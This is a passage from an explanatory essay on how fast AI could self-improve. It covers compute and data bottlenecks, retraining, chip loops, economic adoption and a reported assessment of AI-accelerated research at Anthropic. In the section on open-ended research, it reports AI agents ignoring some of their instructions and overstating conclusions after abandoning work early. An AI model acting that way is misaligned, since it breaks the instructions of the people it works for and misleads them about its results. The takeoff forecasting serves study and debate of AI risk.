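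Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains when they compared designs at several sizes. The LSTM was the standard design for language before the transformer. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computation to match an LSTM at a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth at a more demanding level. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes by a factor of 2.6.

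These multiply to about 3,360, or almost 12 doublings of efficiency. More than 10 of the doublings came from the two changes whose benefits grow with scale. On a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the period's total progress might be a factor of about 20, or just over four doublings.

A developer could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress without discovering anything. Suppose it trains a transformer of the same design every year, each time with more chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformer's efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. It would show no improvement over an ordinary transformer. The apparent progress would stop if the developer could get no more chips.

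Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it above 100 adds nothing.

This strengthens the objection in two ways. First, it gives more reason to suspect that existing estimates of r credit researchers with gains that came from chips, a concern that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also raises. Second, scarce compute would make some good ideas hard to recognise. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. Copies restricted to small experiments might discard an idea as important as the transformer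 because it looked ordinary in a small test.

However, the evidence has serious limitations. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had fewer than 30 million parameters. Ho notes that their results for 2023 rely on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, and the way gains depend on scale may change with scale. Few researchers have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that their main result held when they changed the difference between the two trends by 25%, but they did not test better data experimentally, and they left out the training that teaches models to reason at length.

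Ho thinks that better data explain a large part of recent progress. In February 2026, he wrote that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which would be strange if most gains came from larger runs. He suggests that AI researchers might cause an intelligence explosion just by building better practice tasks for models to learn from. This supports Davidson's argument that a bottleneck has to block every route to better AI to limit the speed-up, since copies would choose the route that needed the least compute.

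Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way researchers could make progress with limited computing power. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The modest progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP doesn't refute this, because the best-funded researchers weren't trying to improve algorithms at that scale.

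### Why faster measured progress points the other way

Many forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume that training efficiency triples every year. Ho reviewed the available estimates and put the figure at around 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. If the same research effort produced 10-fold rather than 3-fold growth, r must be roughly twice as high, because 10-fold growth contains about twice as many doublings.

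On Ho and Whitfill's figures, that would raise r from just under 1 to about 2 if compute kept growing. With fixed compute and ρ at 0, r would still be only about two thirds, and efficiency would have to improve about 30-fold a year to bring it up to 1. This calculation ignores the extra value of more capable copies, which could push r past 1 even if efficiency improved more slowly.

The higher figure is also uncertain. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some companies have better algorithms than the available data show, and that this may influence how much compute they choose to use. Estimates that don't account for this can overstate or understate algorithmic progress. Ho, who co-wrote one of the estimates Whitfill criticises, accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one.

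Faster measured progress supports the case for an intelligence explosion only to the extent that research caused that progress. If most of a 10-fold yearly gain came from running the same few algorithms on more chips, a million AI copies with no extra chips could not reproduce it. They might if the gain came from better data or from ideas that work at any scale.

Ho leans towards strong compute bottlenecks and considers an explosion less likely than he did before his review. He still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson, who argues against the bottleneck objection, puts almost the same event at 10% to 40%, a range that includes Ho's estimate. Both estimates concern a very large explosion, since three years of progress at recent rates would amount to only about three orders of magnitude.

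### Varying compute and labour separately

The effects of compute and labour are hard to separate in company records because the laboratories expanded both at once. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company randomly assign its research teams extra researchers, extra compute, both or neither, and compare how much progress the teams make. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity.

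Doubling an input would show its weight but would not be enough to measure ρ. At α = 0.5, a team with twice the labour would work 1.41 times as fast if ρ were 0 and 1.40 times as fast if it were −0.2, a difference no realistic trial could detect. With 100 times the labour, the team would work 10 times as fast if ρ were 0, 6 times as fast if it were −0.2, and only about twice as fast if it were −1.

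A company can't give a team 100 times as many people, but it could give the team 100 times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. The company could instead keep the team the same size and cut its compute to a hundredth, because in the production function only the ratio of labour to compute determines how much a shortage limits output. The team's output would fall to 10% of normal if ρ were 0, to 6% if it were −0.2 and to 2% if it were −1. The trial would have to last long enough for the team to find new ways of working, or it would exaggerate the bottleneck.

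The cheapest version is a survey. Cunningham and colleagues would ask research managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers could show whether managers feel short of people or chips today, but they would reveal little about the ceiling, for the same reason that a trial with doubled inputs would reveal little.

Someone would also have to test each team's ideas in a training run of nearly the largest size, because an idea that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. Ho and Whitfill note that very few organisations have enough compute for this. They suggest separate experiments on how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. To find out whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow, a company would have to repeat the trial with successive generations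 of models.

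## Training time, data and research judgement

Even with all the computing power they needed for experiments, copies of a human-level AI would not become better researchers until the developer used their discoveries to improve the AI. Some discoveries, such as better instructions, better tools or a faster way to run the existing model, can be used the same day. A new design usually requires training a new model from scratch, which took about three months for a leading system in 2025.

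### What it takes to shorten a training run

The computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. To finish a 90-day run in 45 days, a developer needs either twice as many chips or an algorithm that gets the same result from half the operations. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so the developer needs the better algorithm. If the developer uses that saving to shorten the run, it can't also use it to train a more capable model.

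Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit developers would reach around 2027 on the current trend. Better algorithms and chips together make training about four times as productive each year, or roughly 12% a month. A developer that starts a month later loses a month of computing but does the rest about 12% more efficiently. If the run would have lasted longer than 8.6 months, the lost month is less than 12% of it, so the developer gets more training done by starting later.

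Faster progress shortens the best length for a training run. If software efficiency doubled every month, the same reasoning would put the limit at about six weeks. Developers would have good reason to shorten their runs as AI sped up research.

### How much retraining slows an explosion

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two very different estimates of how much retraining would slow acceleration. In the theoretical estimate, software has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. Training must also take half as long for the whole cycle to go twice as fast, and this requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace without retraining,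 two would be needed with it.

The other estimate comes from a spreadsheet model that starts when AI has just automated AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model, which ignores physical limits.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run took 100 days | Months if the first run took 30 days |
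|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long if training runs still take 100 days when it begins, and about twice as long if they take 30. The theoretical estimate is much lower because it assumes that developers have already been shortening their runs as research gradually sped up. The spreadsheet fits a sudden jump to automated research better, so if weaker AI makes the transition gradual, retraining should add less time than the table shows.

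Forethought describes this work as a rough research note. The spreadsheet assumes that training accumulates, so a model keeps the benefit of its first 100 days when better algorithms arrive. A developer that had to discard the old model with every new design would progress more slowly. But the spreadsheet also leaves out improvements that need no new training run, and these could be large.

Training time delays each new generation of models, and the first is delayed longest. It does not cap the speed of progress in either estimate, because runs keep getting shorter as algorithms improve. If runs still take three months when human-level AI arrives, a takeoff lasting only weeks would have to come from improving existing models.

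### Why code and mathematics are easier to learn

Developers teach models many skills through reinforcement learning, using a program to score the attempts. This suits software, because a computer can run and test the code, and mathematics, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is made up of machine-generated examples. For instance, a developer can have a model write a million problems with solutions, discard those that fail the check and train the next model on the rest.

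The model has to succeed occasionally, or it has nothing to learn from. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, but if it averages one success in a million tries, that chance falls to 0.1%. Developers therefore pay human experts to demonstrate many tasks first. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explanations and scoring rules.

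Skills with slow or rare feedback are much harder to teach this way. A developer can run a thousand attempts at a short program in parallel within minutes, but a five-year business plan takes five years to produce a result. That result also depends partly on luck, and nobody can reset the market to try again.

People learn such skills from far less data than AI systems need. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much. Larger models need somewhat less data, but size alone can't close the gap. In the standard formula for how language models improve, one part of the error shrinks as the model grows and another as the data grow. An infinitely large model would remove only the first part, and Patel calculates that it would still need about a tenth of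 the data.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI becomes far better than the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year of fully automating coding. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that this would take much longer, because an AI cannot become good at most things without practising them, and AI companies lack the data for that practice.

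Reed thinks coding is an exception because the internet contains the programs themselves, whereas for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like teaching it chess from commentary without showing it any games. For example, he says Anthropic's Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but plays it rather badly.

Learning from fewer examples would not solve this problem if no relevant examples existed. Reed also doubts that AI could make the missing data by simulation, since it would have no reliable way to tell whether its practice was working. Automatic scores can mislead even in coding. He cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs. An AI practising politics or business inside a data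 centre might similarly improve its scores without getting better at the job. Some of the necessary information does not exist yet, because customers reveal what they want only when someone offers them a product.

In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in Transformer, Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most skills by working in the real economy. He estimates that the need for data could make takeoff several years longer. Reed thinks that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI would need months of recordings to begin with, the first attempt would fail, and developers would have to work out how to use this new kind of data.

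If takeoff starts when AI automates coding, this delay would lengthen it to years. But a superhuman coder that cannot run a business or negotiate a contract is not yet human-level AI, so if takeoff starts at human-level AI, the delay would postpone it, and it might still be short.

### Better learning algorithms

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that automated researchers would not have to teach every skill with today's methods. They could first look for a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. With such an algorithm, a modest amount of real-world data might be enough. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each one.

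The reply depends on a distinction between a trained model and the method that trained it. A model trained only on chess cannot play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would probably transfer to physical and social ones too. Researchers could check this by developing an algorithm on mathematics and code, then testing it on computer games, accounting software and a few real jobs.

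Reed anticipated this answer and doubts that researchers could choose between learning algorithms without a varied set of real problems to test them on. That objection seems too strong, since digital tasks already vary widely and developers have some access to real work. It is harder to say whether anyone will find the algorithm soon. The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much language model training has improved in this respect. Much of the measured progress may have come from better data.

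Even a very efficient learner would have to wait for some results. Recordings of managers at work might teach an AI to manage as well as they do, but they would not show which of the managers' untried ideas would have succeeded. The reply is therefore more convincing about reaching human level in most jobs than about going far beyond it in jobs where feedback takes years.

Data could also slow the research itself. Developers today can improve their data by paying experts or copying the structure of good software, but an AI that is already better than the experts would have to produce better examples on its own. New techniques would also be harder for models to understand. Current models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of pages about it, and no such literature would exist for a design newly invented by an AI.

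Forethought expects these problems to lengthen each step by a similar proportion, so progress would still accelerate. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 4, 3 and 2.25 months, each three quarters as long as the last. If each takes 50% longer, they take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months, and the whole series takes 24 months instead of 16. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. But its argument requires the proportion to stay about the same. In this example, the acceleration would disappear if the factor multiplying each step's length grew by a third every time, from 1.5 to 2 and so on. That might happen if each new design were harder to learn from human writing than the one before.

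Forethought is less confident about the period before AI automates AI research. It thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay that automation, because developers have plenty of code but few records of good research judgement.

### Two research projects without human direction

A researcher needs judgement to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it and recognise when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this. They used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data.

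For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question but not the answer. It had six days, $3,000 to run the model, a separate budget for experiments, and internet access. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, giving a 2 for the first paper and a 1 for the second, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help with only one software bug. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

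The trouble began when those ideas ran into difficulties. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Both agents could have afforded to explore further, since each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

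The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, including badly chosen data. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the research. By the end they were ignoring some of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying ideas, and had little left for testing the best one properly.

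Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. If agents could do acceptable work on half of all such questions, they would still fail on both of two randomly chosen questions a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. They had days for work that took people months, but they stopped early with money unspent, which suggests that time was not the main problem.

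The detailed logs, which are more informative than the grades, show that the agents could carry out experiments but could not tell when the experiments were too weak to answer the question. Running more copies would help only if some of them avoided this mistake and the developer could identify their work. A hundred attempts at one question would cost up to $300,000 plus the cost of the experiments, which a large company could easily afford. But the agents' own review system rejected every draft it was given, so nobody knows whether it can distinguish a good draft from a bad one.

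Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that AI progress may not depend much on this kind of research. A developer can improve its models a great deal by working towards clear numerical targets, and agents are much better at that. People can also supply the judgement that agents lack by choosing the questions and leaving the experiments to the agents.

Research judgement would limit the speed of research for as long as people had to supply it. If judgement takes up a tenth of researchers' time, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. This limit would disappear once AI could judge research as well as a skilled person. Until then, AI would not have reached human level in research, so AI's poor judgement would delay the start of takeoff but need not slow it afterwards.

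The length of the postponement depends on how quickly AI can learn research judgement. AI companies have an advantage because they employ experts in the subject and can watch real projects succeed or fail. But learning from projects uses up experiment compute, and a careful review takes an expert days. At two days per review, grading 1,000 practice papers would keep eight experts busy for a year. Kirgis and colleagues think that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could remove this obstacle and allow quick progress through reinforcement learning.

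## Chips, factories and adoption outside the laboratory

Even if research speeds up inside a laboratory, people still have to build chip factories and reorganise hospitals. Years may pass before people use an AI for a job it can already do, and more years before that use changes the physical world. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

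Bostrom, LessWrong and Davidson define takeoff by capability. Christiano defines it by world output, which rises only after firms have put AI to work. Surveys of firms measure adoption, but none of these definitions is based on the speed of adoption alone.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring the pace of change in the physical world directly, by progress in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all of their scientists' intellectual work in 2028. On the fast view, the fields change little for some months while AI improves its own software, then make centuries of progress within months or even days. On the slow view, AI progress takes off only once machines also do the physical work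 of making chips, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most sceptics expect AI to make research modestly faster at best, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

### Chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops besides the one in software. AI could design better chips, which would run more and better AI. AI and robots could also build more chip factories, and the extra chips would run more AI to design better robots.

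| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | a trillion-fold |
| Chip design | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes chip-printing machines | Many months to adapt factories and produce the new chips | 65% | a million-fold |
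| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the percentages ignore regulation and conflict. The slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate. If robots can do all the work of making robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design speeds growth further. In chip design, each doubling of research input has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. That input includes laboratories and equipment, so doubling only the thinking would produce fewer.

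The delays also vary within each loop. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, but an advance by ASML has to go into new machines, which must be built and installed before they can make any chips. Forethought thinks AI could eventually shorten even the longest delays, and notes that fruit flies, whose brains perform computation, can double in number within days. This shows that physics allows things that compute to reproduce very fast, but it helps little in estimating how soon engineers could do the same with chips, as Forethought partly concedes.

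A software explosion that stalls could resume when more chips arrive. In what Forethought calls the "bumpy" scenario, software quickly becomes about 1,000 times as efficient, then progress slows until growth in chips restarts it. More chips can run more copies of the AI to look for further software improvements, so software progress no longer has to sustain itself.

The growth equation for software research shows how large this effect could be. If the returns to software research, r, are 0.7 and copies don't get in each other's way, software progress would keep slowing down with a fixed stock of chips. If the stock of chips doubles every year instead, software progress settles at about 2.3 doublings a year, which is r/(1 − r). Chips and software together then multiply the labour of the copies about tenfold each year.

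That growth is fast but steady, and it would accelerate if AI also sped up the supply of chips. If chips doubled every six months, software would settle into doubling about 4.7 times a year. The calculation leaves out compute for experiments, which would also grow with the stock of chips, so it probably understates the benefit.

Forethought also considers a "rapid" scenario, in which software becomes at least a million times as efficient within months. The resulting AI finds ways to build factories so quickly that growth in chip production takes over as the driver of progress before software gains slow down. In the "gradual" scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only once factories are automated. Significantly superhuman AI then arrives only after a long industrial expansion, which would be a soft takeoff.

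### The case for slow deployment

Factories, hospitals and law firms have to adopt AI before it can change them. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this would take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which still allows for profound effects.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages, each with its own speed limit, and uses programming as an example. Researchers invent language models, companies turn the models into code editors, and individuals start making simple apps with them. In the last stage, organisations, laws and habits adapt to the technology.

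Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often needs many people to agree. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that earlier technology has often already sped up the parts of a job that AI can do, while regulation or other outside constraints hold back the rest. Competition may also waste some of the gains. For example, a legal case won't end any sooner if the lawyers on both sides can write twice as many motions.

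Sarma and colleagues use electricity as their main precedent, noting that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. They doubt that AI will take as long, because cloud services can distribute software almost instantly and a capable AI could help with its own deployment. Unlike an electric motor, a human-level AI could retrain staff, rewrite old software and advise a factory owner on how to rearrange the building, though it could not grant itself the licence needed to practise medicine.

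Narayanan and Kapoor answer that distributing a product is not the same as getting people to use it well. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. But they also report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which weakens the second example. The main obstacle seems to have been that users had to select the model from a menu, and OpenAI removed that step in a single release.

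Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Their argument is convincing about deployment, since a drug developed with a cleverer model still needs a regulator's approval. It is less convincing about building, since developers can improve software on chips they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

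### Weak links

Even where firms adopt AI quickly, total output may grow slowly. The economist Charles Jones points out that a desk computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, its average for 150 years. Jones argues that this is because production depends on its weakest links. For example, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger despite all its advanced machinery.

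Suppose a surveyor spends four hours a day measuring a site and four hours writing a report on it. If AI writes the reports instantly, the surveyor can measure two sites a day instead of one. Automating half the work doubles output, but output can't rise further until measuring gets faster too, however good the AI becomes at writing. If one person did all the measuring and another all the writing, the AI would not increase output unless the writer learned to measure.

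Most of the economy is more flexible than this, because people can partly replace expensive things with cheap ones. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate the effect of making some tasks infinitely productive while leaving the rest unchanged:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that goes to the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

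| σ | Software (2% of the economy) | Cognitive labour (a third) | Half of all tasks | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 8,000 |

In this formula, making half of all tasks free at most doubles output if σ is 0.5 or less. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive labour would raise output by only about a fifth. But these figures assume that displaced workers stay idle. If people were the only input and all of them could move to the remaining tasks, automating half the tasks at σ = 0.3 would multiply output by 2.7 instead of 1.35.

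Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI automating research as well as production. If automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even the second simulation is a soft takeoff when measured by output.

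These results are preliminary and depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated each year. They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

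A more basic objection is that the ceiling on output disappears once every task is automated. At σ = 0.3, making 95% of tasks free multiplies output by only 3.6, because the remaining 5% limit it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) therefore argues that explosive growth is hard to avoid if full automation is possible. It could be avoided only if the last tasks were so much harder than the early ones that automation took many decades.

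Jones and Tonetti agree that the explosion comes when the last weak links disappear. So they disagree with people who expect fast growth mostly about how soon machines could care for a confused patient at night or rewire an old house. Human-level AI would supply a vast research staff to develop robots for such jobs, but neither simulation includes this research effort. The law could still reserve some work for people. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, leaves out such rules, including any that might protect lawyers and judges.

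Weak links can delay some consequences of AI, but Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may make dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before AI could run a bank.

### What firms reported in 2026

In 2026 surveys, AI adoption was growing but far from complete. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question, according to figures published in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI by around 2031, though new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

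Large companies are moving faster. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of those surveyed reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax, no more than the year before.

None of these figures measures how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether it uses a chatbot for its newsletter or has handed half its programming to AI. Earnings are also a poor guide to productivity. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Firms also pay for new systems and training before they see the benefits.

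The surveys fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than claims that AI is already transforming most businesses. They provide little evidence about takeoff as Bostrom defines it, because they cover the use of AI in ordinary firms, not the abilities of the best systems inside the companies that build them.

### Laboratories as their own first customers

An AI developer can put a new model to work on its own research the day it finishes training. Forethought expects software research to be the first of the three kinds of work to be automated, partly because developers have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to automate them. Anthropic's use of roughly 30,000 internal agents suggests that developers adopt their own systems quickly. If the software loop is strong enough, slow adoption elsewhere need not slow progress in AI capabilities.

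The argument for a hard takeoff is weaker for chips than for software. Other companies design the chips, and much of their knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices without reaching an AI developer's training data. Hardware experiments also happen in the physical world, so automatic feedback is harder to get. Chip production also requires mining, transport and construction, and every firm involved would have to reorganise its work. If software progress stalled and the next stage depended on chips, the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would slow takeoff.

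Slow adoption might also slow the laboratories themselves, since customers' payments help to buy their chips. How much this matters depends on the length of the takeoff. During a software explosion lasting a few months, developers would mostly use chips they already had, and extra revenue could not buy many more because a new factory takes years to build. A developer could even switch chips from serving customers to research, as long as it could afford to lose the income for a while.

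Over several years, revenue matters much more. Suppose a developer spends $100 billion a year on chips, half from revenue and half from investors. If its spending doubles every year while its revenue grows by 40% a year, after three years it spends $800 billion a year and takes in about $137 billion. Investors would then have to provide about $663 billion a year, about 13 times as much as at the start. They or a government might do so if they expected superintelligence soon. Otherwise the developer would have to slow its purchases.

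If growth in its chip stock then fell from 100% to 40% a year, software progress in the earlier example (r = 0.7) would settle at about 1.1 doublings a year instead of 2.3. Slow adoption could therefore make a soft takeoff much slower. But revenue depends on how much customers pay, which the share of firms using AI does not measure. A few industries that use AI heavily, such as software, could pay for many chips even if most firms barely used it.

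## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI developers are the first users of their own models, so a speed-up in AI research should appear first in their internal records. For years outsiders knew only what the companies chose to publish from those records. That changed for one company in November 2026, when METR, the Berkeley nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI.

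### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger thezvi quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The assessors saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, though some particularly sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

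The main public evidence is a benchmark index, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company gained about as much in one year as in the previous two, according to the report quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

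METR gave a wider range for its own conclusion, saying that it would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or of 3. That seems sensible, because the confidence interval covers noise in the scores but not the possibility that the scores are a poor guide to what the models can do.

The estimated speed-up depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with that model, gave an estimate of 1.7. Adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9.

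These models also help distinguish faster progress from a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one new method adds a one-time gain of 10 points. The index rises by 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, and then returns to its old pace. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models could explain Anthropic's progress this way, with Claude Mythos as the jump. The unreleased models kept up the faster pace after Mythos, which makes that explanation much less plausible, but three models finished within about four months are still a short record.

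METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, though more compute may still have produced much of the progress itself, as it always had. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the index, that would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. The 80% is very uncertain, and other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

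The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. The index consists of tests that are easy to mark, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast at programming and mathematics but more slowly at choosing a research project. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make that period a poor baseline. If its normal pace was 25% higher than the baseline, the speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

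The index changes over time. abstatisticalconsulting notes in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that Anthropic used 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches, and that the scores of older models shifted slightly. With fewer tests, each one has more influence on the trend.

The measurements could also understate progress. METR warned that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report.

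### From a doubled pace to a takeoff

At twice the old pace, ten years of progress would take five years, which is far too slow for a hard takeoff. Bostrom also defines takeoff as beginning only once AI reaches human level, and people were still in charge of Anthropic's research. For comparison, Davidson and Houlden's median forecast is that software research will go about eight times as fast once AI has fully automated it.

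The speed-up could grow quickly from here, though. If the low end of Davidson's range for the effect of automation is right, a laboratory working at twice its old pace has automated half of its research tasks, and most of the acceleration is still to come. But the speed-up could also stall at that point if the remaining tasks need the kind of judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment lacked.

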